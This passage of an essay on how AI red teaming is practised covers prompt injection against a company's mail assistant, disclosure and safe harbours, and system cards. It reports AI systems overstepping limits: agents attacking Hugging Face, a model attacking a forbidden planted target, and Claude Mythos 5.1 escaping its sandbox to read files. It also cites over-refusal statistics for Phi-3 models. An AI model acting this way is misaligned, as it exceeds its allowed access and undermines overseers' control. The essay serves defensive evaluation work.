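The evidence file holds the attack text, so managers can circulate the finding without spreading a working attack.

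The finding should include both success rates. The 6% is the success rate across a varied set of emails, while the 70% means engineers can expect to see the attack work within a few tries. Some companies require the second kind of evidence. OpenAI (2026) pays outsiders who find ways to hijack its agents with injected text, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 6% of the time, even though a fraudster who could repeat it 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

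### Flaws without a complete fix

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure keeps a flaw private for an agreed time so that the maker can prepare a repair and users can install it. With AI, there may be no complete repair to wait for. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that better filters and training can reduce the risk of prompt injection but can't eliminate it. Harmful replies are also harder to reproduce, explain and rate than ordinary software flaws.

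Several developers may have the same flaw without knowing it. For example, OpenAI fixed a training-data flaw that later turned up in Google's models. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented the repeat, though one case can't show that Google would have acted on a warning. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the person who finds a flaw has to work out who else is affected and contact each company.

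Developers can't recall weights they have published, so announcing a flaw in them warns users but also helps attackers exploit it. Yet the longer disclosure periods that Sinha and colleagues want would protect nobody if attackers found the flaw themselves.

Sinha and colleagues also propose a way to record progress on flaws that nobody can fully fix. Software security has one list for kinds of weakness, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and another for particular flaws in particular products, the CVE register. Microsoft's testers classified the flaw in the video-processing service as CWE-918, server-side request forgery. The developers fixed it, but CWE-918 remains on the list because other programmers will make the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues would similarly treat an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. The parts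 company could then record its own vulnerability as fixed while indirect prompt injection stayed open as a class.

It is hard to decide when two attacks on an AI system exploit the same flaw. A CVE entry often points to a specific mistake in the code, but a fraudster can reword a malicious email indefinitely. If each wording counted as a new flaw, the register would fill up with near-copies. It would be more useful to define a flaw by the attack's route and the missing control. For example, a stranger's email can trigger an invoice search, and nothing checks where the result goes.

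### The DEF CON event of 2024

At DEF CON in August 2024, the organisers of Generative Red Team 2 asked hackers for documented flaw reports instead of single successful prompts. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event from the organisers' side. Hackers tested OLMo, an openly released language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screened for harmful requests and replies. The model card, which described what OLMo was for and how well it worked, contained deliberately unachievable claims. Any behaviour that contradicted the card counted as a flaw.

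Judges from the institute and its safety partner assessed whether each flaw was significant, supported by the evidence and in violation of the documentation. CSET (2024) explains that participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. The software logged every prompt and reply, which made it harder to submit only the failures. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

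The organisers had only three months to prepare, so they combined four existing pieces of software. None let participants label replies by hand as safe or unsafe, the feature that McGregor and colleagues most wanted to add. Many participants didn't know what an acceptable report looked like. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, most often because a report contained one example of a known type of failure and no evidence of a wider problem.

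To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer found both the original standard and the later change frustrating, but kept talking to the judges, learned to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues still recommend rewarding single examples, within limits.

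While processing reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard was set more permissively than they expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, but OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Testing either model alone would have missed this problem. Participants couldn't see the setting, though many of their reports reflected it.

Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The model card seemed to permit using the model for legal advice, and the judges had the card changed to exclude it. The change may deter careful users, but the model could still give the advice. If a flaw is defined as a failure to do what the documentation says, a developer can resolve it by claiming less in the documentation. A client should therefore ask whether a "resolved" finding led to a change in the system or only in its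 documentation.

### Where outsiders can report

The OLMo judges sat in the same room as the hackers, but someone who finds a flaw in a commercial product may not know whom to contact. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

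Policies that mentioned AI flaws mostly accepted those with familiar consequences, such as access to another customer's data. Prompt injection was accepted in 10 of 14 policy mentions, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is a sensible reason to reject a report of a rude reply, but a poor one if the reply helps someone make a weapon. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but occasionally runs private programmes for particular harms, including biological risks.

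Piao and colleagues identified nine companies that actively encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Priceline, Mozilla, Atlassian and Skyscanner.

Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would tag each report and pass it to subscribers. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system that does some of this. The reporter fills in 6 to 30 fields, gets a report that other organisations' software can read, and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. An early question is about child sexual abuse material, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. If the answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report.

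Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, MITRE and others, and write that several of these partners have committed to connecting to it. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI could let the mail assistant's testers avoid filling in separate forms for the model's provider and the maker of the mail software, but neither company would have to act on a report.

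### Legal protection for testers

The parts company's testers have a contract, while independent researchers often risk a ban or a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The companies' terms prohibited jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. The paper proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith.

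A promise not to sue researchers doesn't stop a company from suspending their accounts, so *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* also calls for a "technical safe harbor" against suspensions and similar obstacles. Access programmes don't necessarily provide one. The Future of Life Institute noted in its *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety researchers about $1,000 in credits but still applied their standard usage policies.

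In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne (2026) says organisations that adopt it agree to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so the parts company could not use it to authorise attacks on its provider's model.

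Legal protection for researchers has a similar gap. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

Adoption of AI safe harbours is hard to measure. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others, but a clause written for ordinary security research may not protect someone who tests a model for harmful advice. HackerOne applies its older security safe harbour to new programmes by default, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement of the AI version named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's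 request for comment.

### Attack and repair at Microsoft

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes in some detail the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to make its small Phi-3 language models safer. Microsoft's developers assembled examples of safe replies, trained the models on them and ran automated tests. The company's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the developers, then attacked the most promising versions. The developers used its findings in the next set of training examples, and the cycle began again.

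After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. The red team's findings had also shaped the training, so the models may have improved most on attacks resembling the ones in the set. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that the red team hadn't tried. Microsoft's testers later found that a related model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted common jailbreaks but produced violent content and fake news when the testers built up a role-play over several messages.

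Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the prompts it should have refused and 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%, respectively. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% and only 2.4%, so developers can sometimes get similar protection with far fewer mistaken refusals.

The red team returned for two weeks to test Phi-4, the next generation. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the team computed strings of characters that defeated Phi-3-medium, but these didn't work on Phi-4. Computing new strings against Phi-4 would have revealed more about its resistance. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend continuous "purple teaming", which combines attack and defence, partly because a repair can create new risks.

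### Retesting the mail assistant

If the parts company's engineers block the wording of the 18 successful emails, all 18 will fail, but the fraudster may only need to change a few words to succeed again. Even a partial improvement on those emails can be misleading, because the testers selected them for having worked once. Email 114 has proved reliable, but if the other 17 each have a 20% chance of success, only three or four of them will work on a second try, even without a repair.

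The testers can guard against both problems by giving the engineers nine of the emails and keeping nine back. They then send every email ten times to the old version and ten times to the repaired one. They also try another route to the same harm, the image link in a clerk's summary, and send 200 legitimate requests for invoice details to see what the repair breaks. Here are invented results for two possible repairs:

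| Test | Old version | Block the reported wording | Restrict the sending tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine emails the engineers saw | 27 of 90 succeed | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nine emails kept back | 25 of 90 succeed | 24 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Image link in a summary | 10 of 50 succeed | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Legitimate requests | 0 of 200 blocked | 0 of 200 | 12 of 200 |

Blocking the wording stopped the reported examples but almost no others. Restricting the sending tool to addresses on file also stopped the emails that had been held back, because the restriction works regardless of what the model has read. It did not fix the image link, which needs a separate repair, such as turning off automatic image loading in the clerks' mail program.

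The testers should then attack the new restriction knowing how it works, since a fraudster may figure that out from the assistant's replies. The testers might try to change a customer's address on file or forge a message from a real customer. The engineers should keep all these tests and rerun them whenever the model, the filter or a tool changes.

The 12 blocked requests might come from customers writing from new addresses. If the company asks clerks to approve such requests by hand, the testers need to test the clerks too, because a fraudster could pose as a customer's new accountant.

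## How far practice has changed

Companies publish far less about their real tests than the parts company's testers would hand over, so outsiders have to judge changes in practice from partial accounts. Five features would suggest that AI testing has moved towards security practice:

| Feature | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A stated adversary | The attacker's aim, access and resources, in more detail than "a malicious user" |
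| System-level scope | Attacks on the product with its tools, permissions, filters and ordinary software |
| Work before and after the attacks | A plan dated before the test, a record of what the defenders noticed, and retests of the repairs |
| Comparable results | The goal, configuration, number of tries and judge, so that another team could repeat the test |
| Consequences | A finding that changed, delayed or stopped the product |

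The lack of an adversary counts against a test only if its organisers present it as an imitation of attackers.

A framework can spread without changing how people work. MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's testing manual show what those organisations recommend. A testing firm can put an ATLAS number next to each finding at the end of a job, even if it didn't use the framework to choose its tests. A team works by a framework if it would have tested differently without it. For example, the mail assistant's testers prepared a delayed instruction because ATLAS describes one as a way around limits on an agent's tools. Frameworks and citations are easy to find, but the test plans that would show how teams work are mostly confidential.

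None of the 99 papers on AI red teaming in the 2025 review described a pre-engagement stage, so even a short public account of an attacker and a scope is an improvement.

### Microsoft's mix of work

Between 2021 and 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team moved from application security towards content harms, while critics were asking for more security. Bullwinkel and colleagues show the yearly shares of the two kinds of work only in a bar chart, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

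Four of their five case studies concern a model's behaviour. In one, the testers wrote malicious instructions on top of an image. The model usually refused such instructions when they came as text but often followed them when they were in the image. In another, the testers sent each prompt in a set to an image generator 50 times and recorded by hand whether it drew the secretary or the boss as a woman. The other two are the automated telephone scammer and the distressed chatbot user. In the fifth, the video-processing service had a conventional software flaw.

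Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate lessons, so the cases are not evidence that four-fifths of the team's 80 or more operations were about content. Red teaming can also stay methodical when its subject changes. Generating fifty images per prompt is a more careful measurement than taking a single screenshot, and the team describes a biased image generator in the same five terms as a server flaw.

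But a team can fill in the terms with little detail. In both the image case and the video case, the Actor is an "adversarial user" whose aim, budget and level of skill are not stated, so a reader can't judge whether either attack would be worth the effort. Only the video case describes the repair. Microsoft's internal records may contain all of these details, but the published cases are only partial evidence that the team specifies an adversary and that its findings have consequences.

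Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team, defends the mixture. In an article published by Microsoft, he calls security and responsible AI "different facets of the same coin" and wants all of a system's risks examined together before customers get it. This makes sense for customers, who can be hurt by either kind of failure. It also requires one team to be good at both, and Microsoft has begun to look outside for some of the expertise.

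In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's two parts: gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, and a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red team in operations where it lacks knowledge of a language, a region or a type of attack.

The gifts are small. Pistorius (2026) reports that a University of Washington lab received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for a New York University group that studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI. If the other 16 labs received the same amount, the total was $450,000. The money came with no restrictions or deliverables, so Microsoft didn't ask the labs to use a threat model or any other method. That is good for independent research, but it means the gifts are little evidence of how Microsoft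 tests its products.

The network of specialists could change the testing more directly, because someone who knows how fraudsters write to businesses in Lagos or São Paulo can help a team imitate them accurately. Microsoft has announced the number of labs but not how many specialists have joined, which products they have tested or what they found.

### Google's distinction

Google was already using "red teaming" in its security sense before the DEF CON contest popularized the other meaning. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (July 2023) reserved the term for simulating an attacker who pursues a specific goal in a specific scenario from beginning to end. They called the search for prompts that produce undesirable results "adversarial testing" and assigned it to the engineers who build the product. They also expected most attacks on AI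 systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats.

Google's current account of its red teaming, *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), fits most of the features in the table. The testers begin by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The rules of engagement limit the testers to systems that Google's parent company owns and manages, and forbid bribery and threats. The testers must also avoid real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They log everything they do and afterwards compare the log with what the defenders detected, as a bank's red team would.

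Google's team simulated the same six types of attack in 2026 as in 2023, from prompt attacks to the theft of a model, which suggests more continuity than change. But the emphasis has moved to models that are part of a product and can act. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only under those conditions, and they cite agents that read business documents or unlock a front door as attractive targets.

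Both accounts come from Google's own staff, and neither includes success rates or follows a particular finding through to its fix. Fabian and Rosenblatt also acknowledge that real-world attacks on AI have so far been rare. Google's testers therefore have to predict some of their adversary's methods, however carefully they describe the adversary.

### Two system cards

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. Two appeared in the first days of September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable release at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations.

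| Feature | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated adversary | Partly. OpenAI varies the number of tries its simulated attackers get, but mostly doesn't specify who they are or what they would gain | Partly. The weapons tests assume a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon |
| System-level scope | Partly. The jailbreak tests leave out the production filters, but other tests put the model in realistic email, browser and sales software | Partly. Anthropic tests prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browsing, and chooses between the versions with and without safeguards |
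| Work before and after the attacks | Partly. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing | Partly. Outside testers' results feed into the decision to launch, and Anthropic monitors the model's use by its own staff |
| Comparable results | Partly. An outside company's benchmark has a stated number of attacks and tries | Partly. Anthropic uses an outside injection benchmark and names the configuration in each test |
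| Consequences | Yes. OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face | Yes. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in its filters because the model had become better at hacking |

Feffer and colleagues found much less in the exercises they reviewed in 2024. The largest remaining gap is in how the adversary is described. OpenAI's attackers can adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. The number of attempts is a good measure of persistence, but it is only one part of a threat model, and a company can't tell from it whether the attacker resembles the fraudsters it faces.

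OpenAI's results on prompt injection show why the number of tries and the choice of attacks have to accompany a rate. On the company's own tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%. On 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 tries per scenario succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition explains only part of the gap between the two sets of tests. Fifteen independent tries with a 0.21% chance each would succeed about 3% of the time:

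1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 0.03

The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and the tasks. Both figures are for the same model, but a buyer who saw only the 99.79% would probably expect a safer mail assistant than a buyer who saw only the 8.5%.

Another set of OpenAI's tests is closer to the parts company's situation, although it has no outside attacker. The models worked in realistic office software with similar-looking files, complicated permissions and ambiguous instructions, like the clerk's request to send an invoice to "Anna". Astra leaked data in 4.3% of these deliberately difficult tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask the user, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's barely changed, at 4.5%. So telling a fairly careful model to ask for confirmation may add little protection against leaks, and a company that wants more would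 have to restrict the sending tool.

OpenAI also turned an incident involving its own models into a test, as security teams often do. The attack on Hugging Face had centred on difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI took some of the hardest and planted a second target in the software that ran the test, which a well-behaved model would leave alone. At its highest reasoning setting, and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The test treats the company's own model as the adversary. OpenAI cautions that a test with two planted targets can't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

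Anthropic's testing also revealed a system-level weakness. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Although the partner was testing the model, the finding concerned the software around it.

Comparing developers has become a little easier because OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score so far on the benchmark. But OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, using attacks from the first half of 2026, so a fair ranking would need Anthropic's results under the same conditions. OpenAI also warns against comparing most of its scores with those in its earlier cards, because the policies, graders and data change.

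There is less agreement about what counts as failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak almost immediately after Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic replied it wasn't a real one. By September the company said it had found no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which at least implies a graded scale.

Similar doubts remain about tests for dangerous knowledge. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next card, published in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that readers can't tell which score would have crossed it. For the same reason, Feffer and colleagues had asked for criteria to be set before the test. If a developer decides what a result means after seeing it, outsiders can't check whether the test could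 have stopped the release.

### Buyers, sellers and tutorials

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have specialist teams and good reasons to describe them favorably. Most companies that use AI have to buy their testing or do it themselves. Besides the testing manual, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists two aids for buyers: a product survey from the second quarter of 2026 and a set of criteria for judging firms and tools. These show that there is a market and that buyers need help with it. To learn whether the criteria have changed practice, one would have to compare contracts from before and after their publication and see whether firms that used to offer a fixed set of prompts now ask who the attacker is.

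OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, suggests that a leading developer expects customers to want such tests. It doesn't show that customers want threat models. Because a model developer now owns Promptfoo, customers who use it to compare models also have a reason to check its results with an independent tool.

The consultancy Thoughtworks has given one of the few outside opinions on ATLAS. In April 2026, Thoughtworks (2026) rated it "Assess" in its regular technology review, meaning that it is worth exploring. This rating ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS to support threat modelling and has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". The rating is encouraging but modest, given that MITRE launched ATLAS five years earlier.

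The older usage also persists in tutorials. Aracan begins the Red Hat guide with a company that has just given its staff a chatbot to summarise documents and help new employees. The security team asks whether anyone can jailbreak it, and Aracan answers with a garak scan of the model. The scan is a sensible first step that the reader can run on hardware the company already owns. But a thief would be more interested in the documents, and the question about jailbreaking doesn't cover who can add to them or who can see the summaries.

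*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* describes a more careful example of testing with prompts, although the test is a benchmark by the definitions used in security. In September 2026 the data company Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that the worst performer, an open-weight model, gave usable help with an attack in reply to 44% of them. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Each prompt was a single message, and a language model judged the replies.

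The preparation behind it is good, however. Scale's graders score the user's request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look worse. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A reply containing working scanning software is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. The graders also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

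Oathout and colleagues recommend going further and testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, with security experts judging whether the result is dangerous. Code that looks alarming may not work, and a set of prompts can't test for that. The 44% comes from single replies, so it doesn't measure what the same models could build as agents. Even the agent test covers attacks that use AI, not attacks on a product like the mail assistant.

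Evidence about ordinary companies is the weakest. Piao and colleagues stated their sample of 264 companies, but they counted policies for reporting flaws, and a company can have a good policy and poor tests. A useful survey would randomly sample companies that have deployed AI products and collect the written scope of each company's most recent test. Asking security managers whether they "do AI red teaming" would be much cheaper but reveal very little, because someone who ran garak once and someone who hired a team for three weeks could both say yes.

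### What governments ask for

The US federal government mostly gives advice on red teaming. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its definition of red teaming, which critics had complained about. NIST's guidance on generative AI recommends red teaming, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urges evaluators to build on established software testing, but neither requires a company to document what kind of attacker it is testing against.

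NIST also works with developers directly. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a partnership to develop shared datasets and more reproducible methods for "adversarial assessments", which could make results easier to compare. Microsoft likens the work to checking that a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes hold up, a comparison that covers accidents but not deliberate sabotage.

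European law goes further for the largest models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can sign the accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they should write risk scenarios, test a model with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and name the kinds of attacker their own security should withstand, such as criminals and insiders who might steal the model.

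Together, these provisions come close to requiring a threat model, but only for severe risks from a few very capable models. They apply to the model's developer, so the parts company, which uses somebody else's model to answer its mail, can switch on the assistant without writing any of this down.

These rules have had some effect on developers. Anthropic hires outside evaluators under a compliance framework it wrote for the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. The evaluators test versions of its models that have been trained against harmful behaviour and versions that have not. Anthropic still runs most of the evaluations itself. It had also worked with outside testers before these rules, so the rules may have formalised an existing practice.

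The strictest duty to imitate a particular attacker comes from banking law. If a large European bank must undergo threat-led testing and the systems in scope include an AI assistant, the testers would have to consider how real criminals might use it. The bank would be tested because it is important to the financial system, so the same assistant at a smaller firm might get no such test.

### Agents as the cause

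Much of the change in scope might have happened without any framework. If a chatbot only answers questions, testers have little to examine besides its answers. Once the same model can read mail, run code and spend money, testers also have to examine the mail tool, the permissions and the payment step, whether or not they know of a framework such as ATLAS.

The order of events supports this explanation. MITRE published its first catalogue of attacks on AI in 2020, yet CSET's account of a December 2024 workshop still described most exercises as tests of single models. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the wider scope of Microsoft's work partly to agents, whose higher privileges and access to tools give attackers more ways in and increase the damage they can do. Google kept the same published list of attacks but shifted its attention to what agents can do. OpenAI ran its test with the planted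 target after its agents had attacked a real company.

Agents explain less about the other features. A developer whose product can send mail has to test the sending tool, but doesn't have to decide what kind of criminal would misuse it, record the number of attempts or save a dated plan. If frameworks have an effect of their own, it should appear in this preparatory work, where the system cards are weakest and public evidence is scarcest. Agents have also changed the frameworks themselves, with MITRE and OWASP rewriting much of their material in response.

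Looking at products without tools would help separate the two causes. If frameworks have changed how people work, teams that test simple chatbots should also be writing threat models by now, even though such simple products don't require it. If only teams that test agents write them, the product is the more likely cause. Red Hat's tutorial has no threat model for its chatbot, but one tutorial is too little evidence to decide.

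The companies with the best records could help show how far practice has changed without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Microsoft describes every operation in the same five terms, and Google keeps a log of every exercise. Each could publish yearly counts of how many operations imitated a specific attacker, how many included ordinary software, how often the defenders noticed, and how many findings led to a fix that passed a retest.
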